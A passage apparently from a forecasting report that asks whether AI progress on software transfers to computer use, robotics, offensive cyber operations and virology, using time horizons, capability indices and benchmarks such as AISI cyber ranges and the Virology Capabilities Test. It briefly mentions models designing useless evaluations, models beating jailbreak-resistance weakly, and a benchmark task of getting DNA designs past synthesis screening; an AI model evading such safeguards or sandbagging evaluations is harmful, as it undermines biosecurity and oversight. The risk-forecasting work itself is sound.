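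The old tasks take a person about two minutes, though. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what it should do. Claude Opus 4.8 again had the best result, but completed only 20.6% of the workflows. It scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it often did much of the work without getting everything right.

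METR's shortcut gives a rough idea of how the gap between computer use and software changed. With a β of 0.6 and every task treated as if it took the median time, the 42.5% score on the old tasks implies a horizon of about 1.4 minutes. The June 2026 scores imply about 13 minutes on the old tasks and 20 on the new ones. That is three to four doublings in a little over a year, close to the software rate. But Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 35 to 55 times as long. On these figures, computer use kept pace with software but did not catch up.

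The results by task length fit this picture less well. A model with a 20-minute horizon should complete about 40% of half-hour tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of workflows under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed a workflow longer than 163 minutes. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models and 44% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but a model that works from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

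*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use. That seems right, with two qualifications. Its designers deliberately included obstacles that earlier benchmarks neglected, so the workflows are probably harder for models than typical office work of the same length. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Professional work on paper

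Across a much broader range of jobs, success depends surprisingly little on task length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work reported how long each task takes and rated the models' answers. They gave 60% of the answers at least seven out of nine, the rating at which a manager would accept an answer without edits.

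The researchers found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 for each doubling. The latter figure is about a third of METR's cut-off of 0.25, so METR would probably have excluded this dataset. By the researchers' estimate, the success rate of the best models in mid-2024 fell only from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. Those models' 50% horizon would have been around a day, when METR's software horizon was still under an hour.

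Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is shorter than the one for software largely because their curve of success rate against task length is flat, as they point out. If length barely affects success, a small general improvement lets a model do much longer tasks at the same success rate. The same improvement on a curve with METR's β of 0.6 would give a doubling time of about 20 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

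The curve was also flat for computing and mathematical jobs, with a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, and for jobs in the life, physical and social sciences, with a slope of 0.24. The type of test therefore seems to matter more than the field. Each task came with all the necessary information, the models had to answer in at most 700 words, and people judged the result by reading it. A five-day task that fits this format has probably lost much of what makes it take five days. Errors in the reported times could also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's data.

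Many biological tests also use self-contained questions with short answers, so high scores on questions that would take an expert many hours may be weak evidence that a model could carry out many hours of work.

### Physical work

Progress in robotics has been sudden. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by Grid Robotics, collects results from the two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. On RoboDojo, a simulated set of robot tasks, a previous-generation model scored 0.9% and Astra scored 22.5% with the same controls, more than any of the 40 public systems trained specifically to control robots. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this jump, so a field that lags for years can still advance within months.

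Scores remain low on tests with a wider range of tasks, at 19% on one and 23% on another. Most of the results come from preprints and were not reproduced for the review, and some depend heavily on the test rules. One system's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 47% to 1% when other researchers applied the benchmark's own step limit. Many simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. In a test with eight models, the share of runs completed safely dropped from 19.8% to 0.7% when the simulation kept running instead.

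Nobody seems to have fitted a proper time-horizon trend to these results. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen, while Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same generation, had a software horizon of around five hours. AI coding agents using a real robot arm took about 30 minutes to do tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds, which is about 90 times slower. On the software tasks they complete, they are usually several times faster than a person.

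## Why scores in different fields rise together, and what does not transfer

METR found that time horizons in very different fields grew at similar rates. One possible explanation is that most benchmarks partly measure what researchers call a general capability factor, the single underlying score that best explains why models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. If hazardous biological skills depend mainly on this factor, a software trend is informative about them even though programming and pathogens have little in common, but a forecast based on that trend could be wrong by years if the skills depend mostly on something else.

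### One scale for many benchmarks

The best-known measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new models come out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = α × (C − D)

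A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If the curve's steepness is 2, a model scores 88% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is one unit below. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but each benchmark's difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of human working times.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them share benchmarks with each, so both can be placed on one scale. Like METR's calculation, this one ignores release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models still rises steadily over time. Nguyen and Fithian call the index a major alternative to the time horizon. It can combine many more kinds of test, but its units have no meaning outside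 the index, because Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models (R² = 0.81). It also predicted METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues' fitted formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62. For models left out of the fit, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicted time horizons less accurately than a guess made without them. This could be chance, because so few models had both measurements, but it suggests that METR's software tasks measure broad ability at least as much as coding.

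The index also shows a speed-up like the one in METR's data. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Ho and colleagues' detection method isn't very reliable, since it found a speed-up in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. The agreement with METR makes a false alarm less likely here, and if the speed-up was real, it was not confined to software.

### What the earlier studies found about hazardous knowledge

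Two studies from 2024 had already found a strong general factor. Both used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 openly available models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The second component mostly reflected reasoning, and the third mostly reflected programming.

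They then used these components to predict how well models would do as agents on multi-step tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, and programming skill contributed most to the prediction. This is some evidence that skills from coding help with other long tasks, although the agent tests of 2024 were much easier than today's.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests that researchers present as measures of safety measure general capability instead. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computing. Across 26 chat models, general capability correlated at −0.875 with the biology score, −0.811 with chemistry and −0.860 with cybersecurity. The correlations are negative because the study counted correct answers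 as less safe. More capable models therefore tended to answer more of the hazardous questions correctly.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, had correlations of only −0.28 to −0.43 with general capability. A general trend is therefore a fair guide to what models know but a poor one to how well their safeguards hold.

The WMDP result is the most direct support here for forecasting hazardous skills from general progress, but some of the correlation comes from the test format, because WMDP resembles the general-knowledge tests that made up part of the capability score. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any two sensible tests will rank models that differ this much in roughly the same order.

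### The trap in scores that rise over time

A wide range of release dates causes the same problem. Suppose two scores each rise by one point a year. On any given date, models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a model's deviation on one test is unrelated to its deviation on the other. Among models released evenly over four years, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.89, purely because newer models are better at both. The correlation drops to 0.34 among models released evenly over a single year, and to zero among models released on the same day.

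Release dates can inflate correlations between scores in real data too. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a capability score for 757 models had a correlation of 0.88 with release date alone and 0.93 with Epoch AI's index. The paper rightly concludes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that wide date ranges inflate such figures, citing METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to late 2025.

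Forecasts can have large errors even when two scores are highly correlated. Predicting one score from another with correlation *r* gives a typical error of √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations, which is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9. If the best models gain one standard deviation a year, that error equals about five months of progress. Roughly a third of models would be further off than that.

The amount of progress that one standard deviation represents depends on the data. If date explains most of the variation and release dates are spread evenly, one standard deviation is about a year of progress when the dates span three and a half years, and about two years when they span seven.

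| Correlation | Typical error in standard deviations | Error if one standard deviation is a year of progress | Error if it is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 10 months | 19 months |

These conversions rely on a standard deviation representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it doesn't, because modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on Epoch's index, much as they do for IQ.

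Correlation also doesn't measure constant delays. If both scores rose steadily and biology stayed exactly three years behind software, the correlation would still be 1. The five-month error therefore applies only when a forecaster already knows how the two scores relate. For a biological threshold that no model has reached, the forecaster has to guess that relationship.

### Do models of the same age agree?

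A better test is whether models of the same age that do well in one field also do well in others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) came close to this test, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. The main analysis used 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, or 59.6% after Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts.

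On these figures, a shared upward trend accounts for less than half of the general factor. But the size of the drop in the factor's share is very uncertain, and the interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the share started higher, at 90%, and fell by 24 points.

The leaderboard also mixes small, cheap models with large ones released in the same month, so part of the remaining correlation may just reflect the difference between them. In an earlier study that Zhu cites, Ryan Kearns found that adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu could test this only roughly, on 58 entries with known training compute, and found that adding compute to the adjustment did not weaken the factor further. The data are least informative about differences between the leading models at a given time, which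 are what forecasters mostly care about.

Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, leaving out one at a time. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variation in the missing scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, so general capability adds information beyond release date and scale. Using several factors raised this to 81%, but the single average did better under some other statistical methods. A biological forecaster would have a harder task, because Zhu could use the other three professional benchmarks to predict the missing one.

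Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models within shorter periods on four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average correlation between tests was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.73 among seven from the following six months. It was 0.43 among four later models, from the period when developers began training models to reason at length. Four models are too few to establish a decline. If the decline is real, the general factor was weakening just as software progress sped up, and older correlations would overstate how well software capability now predicts capability in other fields.

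One of Krakauer's pairs is closer to the question of software and biology. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The figure comes from a small number of models, probably ones that had all nearly mastered HumanEval, which would hide any relationship. It is still a reason not to assume that the current model that is best at programming also has the most scientific knowledge.

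Agreement is also weaker on less familiar tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests how well models forecast events in a simulated world. Across 31 models, the correlation between their results and Epoch's index was at most 0.63. Even at that correlation, predicting one from the other leaves a typical error of almost 0.8 standard deviations.

### What is left after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in Epoch's benchmark data after the general factor is removed. That factor, the first component, explained about half of the variation, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the data covered a wider mix of newer tests and had many gaps to fill. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced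 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic worked hard on coding and its models did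 not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

In the deep world, progress in software would bring progress in biology. In the contingent world, biology improves only as fast as developers invest in it, so the two trends match only while spending on both grows together. A forecaster who relies on the software trend is then assuming that companies will keep funding biology, even in the areas that worry them. Epoch AI notes that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which looks like the contingent world, although training on those data might still improve models in other fields.

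### Which skills plausibly carry over

Some skills probably transfer between fields more than others. Reading scientific papers takes much the same skill in biology as in computer science. Skill at writing code carries over directly to the parts of biology that consist of analysing data, as does skill at using tools such as search engines and databases.

Recovering from errors matters most for long tasks. In any field, a model that detects a failed step, finds the cause and tries something else can finish work it would otherwise abandon. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* suggests that this may be why a general model did so well at controlling robots without special training. In the review's example, a robot reaches for a cup and misses, but its grasping software reports success. The model checks the camera, finds the cup still on the shelf, looks from another side and tries a different grip.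 Debugging a program involves a similar routine.

Training could make such habits more or less general. When developers train a model on tasks that a program can score, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Software and mathematics suit this method because programs can check the work quickly and usually correctly. A model trained this way may learn to check its own work in any field, or it may learn to rely on having a test to pass, which helps little when no test exists. Models designed useless AI evaluations for METR, which fits the second possibility.

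Slow or noisy feedback makes this kind of training much harder. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 380 attempts at each. If the marking is wrong one time in five, the measured gap shrinks from ten points to six, and the number of attempts rises to almost 1,100. A computer can run and mark that many short programming attempts in hours. Biological experiments can take days or weeks each and often fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. Developers could train on simulated experiments or experts' judgements instead, but the model would then learn to score well on the simulation or with the experts, which may not match what works in a real experiment.

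Software skill is less likely to transfer to physical perception and control. In the robot systems that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes, the general model chooses actions and checks whether they worked, while separate software keeps the robot stable and controls its movements in real time. The review lists limited reaction time and irreversible mistakes among the remaining constraints. A robot that spills a sample can't reverse the mistake the way a programmer can undo a bad edit. Laboratory workers also rely on tacit knowledge, which is scarce in models' training text.

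Developers can also deliberately break the link between general capability and hazardous knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training a finished model to unlearn it. Researchers use WMDP to measure how well such removal works. If the removal succeeds, a model's general capability will overstate its knowledge of weapons. The strong correlations in Ren and colleagues' study come from 2024 chat models, so they can't show how a carefully filtered model would compare.

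### How much weight the general trend can bear

Using a general trend is most justified where nobody has better data. Every large study here found a dominant factor in scores across fields. That factor mostly remains after adjusting for release date, and it extends at least to written tests of hazardous knowledge. Someone who knows only that a new model is far ahead on software should expect it to be better at biology questions too. They would need a specific reason, such as filtering, to expect no change.

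Factor analysis can show that scores rise together only for skills that somebody has tested. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the index. If most benchmarks are self-contained problems with short answers, the general factor will mostly describe skill at those. Epoch AI adds that highly specialised models may get a low index score even if they are very capable in their own field. Dangerous skills are missing from most benchmarks because they are rare, sensitive or expensive to test, so they could be missing from the factor too.

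Dangerous work may also require several skills at once, in which case an AI system can't do it until its weakest skill is good enough. Suppose a task needs five skills, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability but otherwise varies independently. On average, the weakest of the five will be about half a standard deviation below the level that general capability predicts. If capability improves by one standard deviation a year, that delays the task by about six months, even though each skill is highly predictable by itself.

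Variation between developers, by contrast, tends to make the first crossing of a threshold earlier than the general trend implies. A threshold matters as soon as any model crosses it, and the first to do so is likely to be unusually good at biology for its general capability. If four companies have equally capable models and their biological skill varies by the same 0.44 standard deviations, the best of the four at biology will be about five months ahead of the general trend.

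## Cyber capability, the closest test of transfer

Cybersecurity should be the easiest field to forecast from the software trend. Most of the work is reading, writing and running code, and a program can check whether an attack on a test system succeeded. METR's task set includes some cyber tasks, and several groups have estimated how long cyber tasks take skilled people and tested many generations of models on them. Biology lacks most of these advantages, so the software trend would be unlikely to do better there if it failed to predict cyber capability, and a success in cyber would be weaker evidence about biology than a failure.

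### A doubling time that kept shrinking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates time horizons from a set of self-contained cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond both trends.

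AISI uses a method similar to METR's. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks, used expert estimates for the rest, and focuses on the 80% time horizon. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results comparable over time, but it also makes them understate what the models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

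A forecaster starting from those 16 minutes would have expected models to reach eight hours after 4.9 doublings, which take 39 months at AISI's November rate or 23 months at its February rate. Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more. The example exaggerates the error somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best cyber model of its time and six tasks are very few. Even so, the 23-month forecast would probably have been more than a year late.

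AISI couldn't tell whether the two new models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. The models had nearly saturated its tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, also at 80% success and since late 2024. It got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's cyber estimate was 4.7 months, and ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 when it left out one model at a time, so the two rates were too close to tell apart. This is good evidence that the rate of progress in software carried over to cyber, although the estimates aren't fully independent, because they share models and METR's tasks include some cyber work.

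In this case, the software trend was arguably a better guide to cyber capability than the early cyber data. By mid-2025, METR already put the recent software doubling time at about four months. A forecaster who used that figure in November would have come closer than one who used AISI's eight months, but METR's long-run figure of seven months would have been little better than AISI's.

### Other estimates with human times

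Researchers outside government found similar growth rates but very different time horizons. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models had a 50% time horizon of only six minutes, at a time when METR's software horizon was over an hour.

Much of that gap may come from how the human completion times were measured. Many cyber benchmarks use capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a test system to find hidden text. For one important benchmark, the times came from the fastest solvers, who need much less time than the typical professional. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low horizons. In a follow-up note, *extending cyber task horizons*, he added that models had only one attempt at each task.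 *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) had the same problem with times from a hacking competition. The models' estimated horizon depended on what share of the top human teams counted as experts.

A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest leading models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of just over three hours, above both trend lines. The gap between these rates suggests that some of the drop in AISI's estimate, from 8 months to 4.7, could come from where each trend line starts.

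The token budget affects the estimated horizon as much as the human times do. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That increase for the same model is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate since 2024. In its own work, AISI also found that higher token limits raise the estimated horizon.

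It's therefore unclear whether cyber lags behind software at all. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times the Lyptus figure, but a larger budget could account for most of that gap. Combining results from different cyber studies is just as risky. A rise from Peters's six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026 would imply a doubling about every seven weeks, much faster than either study found on its own tasks.

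Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index, which doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A single model can therefore be well ahead of the trend even in a field with this much data.

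Progress was also uneven within cyber. Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to exploit known software weaknesses, but weaker evidence of a jump in finding new ones. In May 2026, reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the increase might be due more to spending than to a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, and raised four false alarms.

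### Completed runs on simulated networks

Most of the tasks behind these horizons test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. The table adds later results on this range and two others.

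| Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every run it finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

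Small differences in these counts mean little. AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 was two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so even the improvement from three to six could be chance. The change on Zero Energy is too large to be chance, since twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true rate of at least 74%.

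AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest range, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Expert judgement therefore underestimated the pace of progress here, as the fitted trends had.

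AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that they aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Even in cyber, then, complete success in a simulation leaves the real-world risk uncertain.

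### From High to Critical in seven months

Such a surprise matters for safety policy, as OpenAI's cyber thresholds show. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its models, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Seven months is less than two doublings at four months each. A forecaster who had equated High with a working day of unaided work and Critical with a working month would have expected Critical 4.4 doublings after High, or about a year and a half.

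The dates depend on OpenAI's caution as well as on what its models could do. *Model Evaluation*, a report on GPT-5.3-Codex by the security company Irregular, describes the High level as a conservative posture that early warning signs can trigger. Irregular found that the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, its test of longer operations. If OpenAI declared High early, the capability may have moved from High to Critical in less than seven months, though the true gap could be longer if OpenAI also declared Critical early.

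The weakness on longer operations didn't last. Epoch AI lists a 29% success rate on CyScenarioBench for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after GPT-5.3-Codex. Strong results on short cyber tasks did not immediately bring success on long ones, but a forecaster who expected a long delay would have been wrong.

### How soon open models catch up

The risk from a capability also depends on who can use it without safeguards. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Lyptus estimate of 5.7 months falls within the newer range.

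AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber tests, so the tests don't justify adding this delay to a biological forecast. The estimate varied even within cyber. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, was about four months behind on the narrow tasks and nearly seven behind on The Last Ones. AISI also says the results can't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In biology, the gap could be wider if developers remove hazardous material from the training data, or narrower if open-weight models already do well on the relevant questions.

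### What biology lacks

Several conditions made progress in cyber capability easier to achieve or measure, and few of them hold in biology, especially once the work moves to a wet lab.

| Condition | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | On computers | Partly in a wet lab, where people work by hand |
| Checking success | A program can usually check at once | Often needs an experiment or an expert's judgement |
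| Trying again | Quick and cheap, and a test system can start afresh | Can take days or weeks and use up materials |
| Practice in training | Plenty of code and tasks that a program can score | Little text captures tacit knowledge, and developers may filter out hazardous material |
| Rehearsing the whole task | Possible on a simulated network | Too dangerous for weapons, so researchers test parts of the work or harmless substitutes |
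| Human working times | Recorded or estimated for hundreds of tasks | Usually only time limits |
| Repeated measurement | Comparable results for models since 2019 | No comparable series |

Feedback can be much cheaper to get in cybersecurity than in biology. A typical run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget, and a program could start many such runs at once. By contrast, AISI used a real wet lab to test whether AI models help non-experts write workable laboratory protocols, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

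Novices also benefit differently in cyber and biology. In a RAND study, people without cyber expertise struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that such people could later solve all of those challenges using AI agents, which could do the work that the chatbots could only explain. In a wet lab without suitable robots, a novice still has to do the steps by hand, so moving from chatbots to agents would help less.

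Slow feedback, manual work and a lack of practice data probably make biological capability grow more slowly than cyber capability. The lack of human completion times and of a long series of results makes that growth harder to measure but doesn't slow it, so a model could become dangerous before anyone had measured a trend.

The recent cyber rate therefore works better as a fast scenario for biology than as a central estimate. Forecasters should also allow for the rate to change, since AISI's estimated doubling time fell by about 40% in three months and the next models exceeded the faster trend.

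## Biology done on a computer

Software skill should carry over most easily to biology done on a computer, since much of it is reading, coding and data analysis. AI models have outscored most experts on written virology questions since 2025, and they now also outscore experts on some design and programming tasks. They do much worse at reproducing a whole study. None of these results is measured in hours of human work, so a forecaster can't place them on METR's chart.

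### Written questions about laboratory work

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, developed it with academic partners. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, with a focus on why experiments go wrong, and often include images. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct on a question with 4 statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance on a question with 10.

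Experts answered questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to the internet but not AI. They averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. The table also includes scores for Claude models from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks results on this test, and SecureBio's own measurements of two newer models.

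| Model | Released or tested | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

Other sources give higher VCT scores. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists. In April, though, SecureBio called GPT-5.5's 52% the highest score it had measured. The higher figures may come from other groups' tests or from a different selection of questions. SecureBio, for example, reports results for the text-only questions separately from the full set. A difference of a few points between two published scores may therefore not reflect a difference between the models.

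SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology from the VCT. The questions also describe each problem in full, whereas in a laboratory someone first has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong and work out which details matter. A beginner may be unable to do either.

Two older tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP, are less informative. LAB-Bench is a broad set of multiple-choice questions on figures, sequences and laboratory protocols. Its ProtocolQA section contains published protocols with artificial errors for the model to find. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real mistakes, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct version. WMDP, which Ren and colleagues used, tests hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz.

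By mid-2025, models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP, but not the VCT. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. They still concluded that the companies' tests weren't strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests couldn't rule it out either, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

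Saturation can also hide progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used exam designers' methods to identify which biology questions still distinguish between models (*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*). Many no longer do, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk. Suppose every model passes the same 80 questions out of 100, and a new model passes 10 of the 20 difficult questions that remain, where its predecessor passed 5. The overall score rises only from 85% to 90%, although the new model passes twice as many of the difficult questions.

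Harder tests have begun to replace the saturated ones. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models write out their answers, and graders check each against a list of points it must and must not contain. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% in April 2026. A few months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave GPT-5.6 Sol 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, around six points above the pre-release result, so the model version or test conditions can apparently change a score by that much.

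World Class Bio is probably the written test closest to Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns replacing a world-leading specialist. But its separate questions with known answers can't test whether a model can decide what to try next or recognise when a plan is failing, as a specialist must.

### Tasks that combine biology and programming

A model with good software skills should have its biggest advantage on tasks where it writes and runs code. *ABC-Bench* tests three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, programming a laboratory robot that handles liquids, and getting a DNA design past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. *ABC-Bench* ran eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python.

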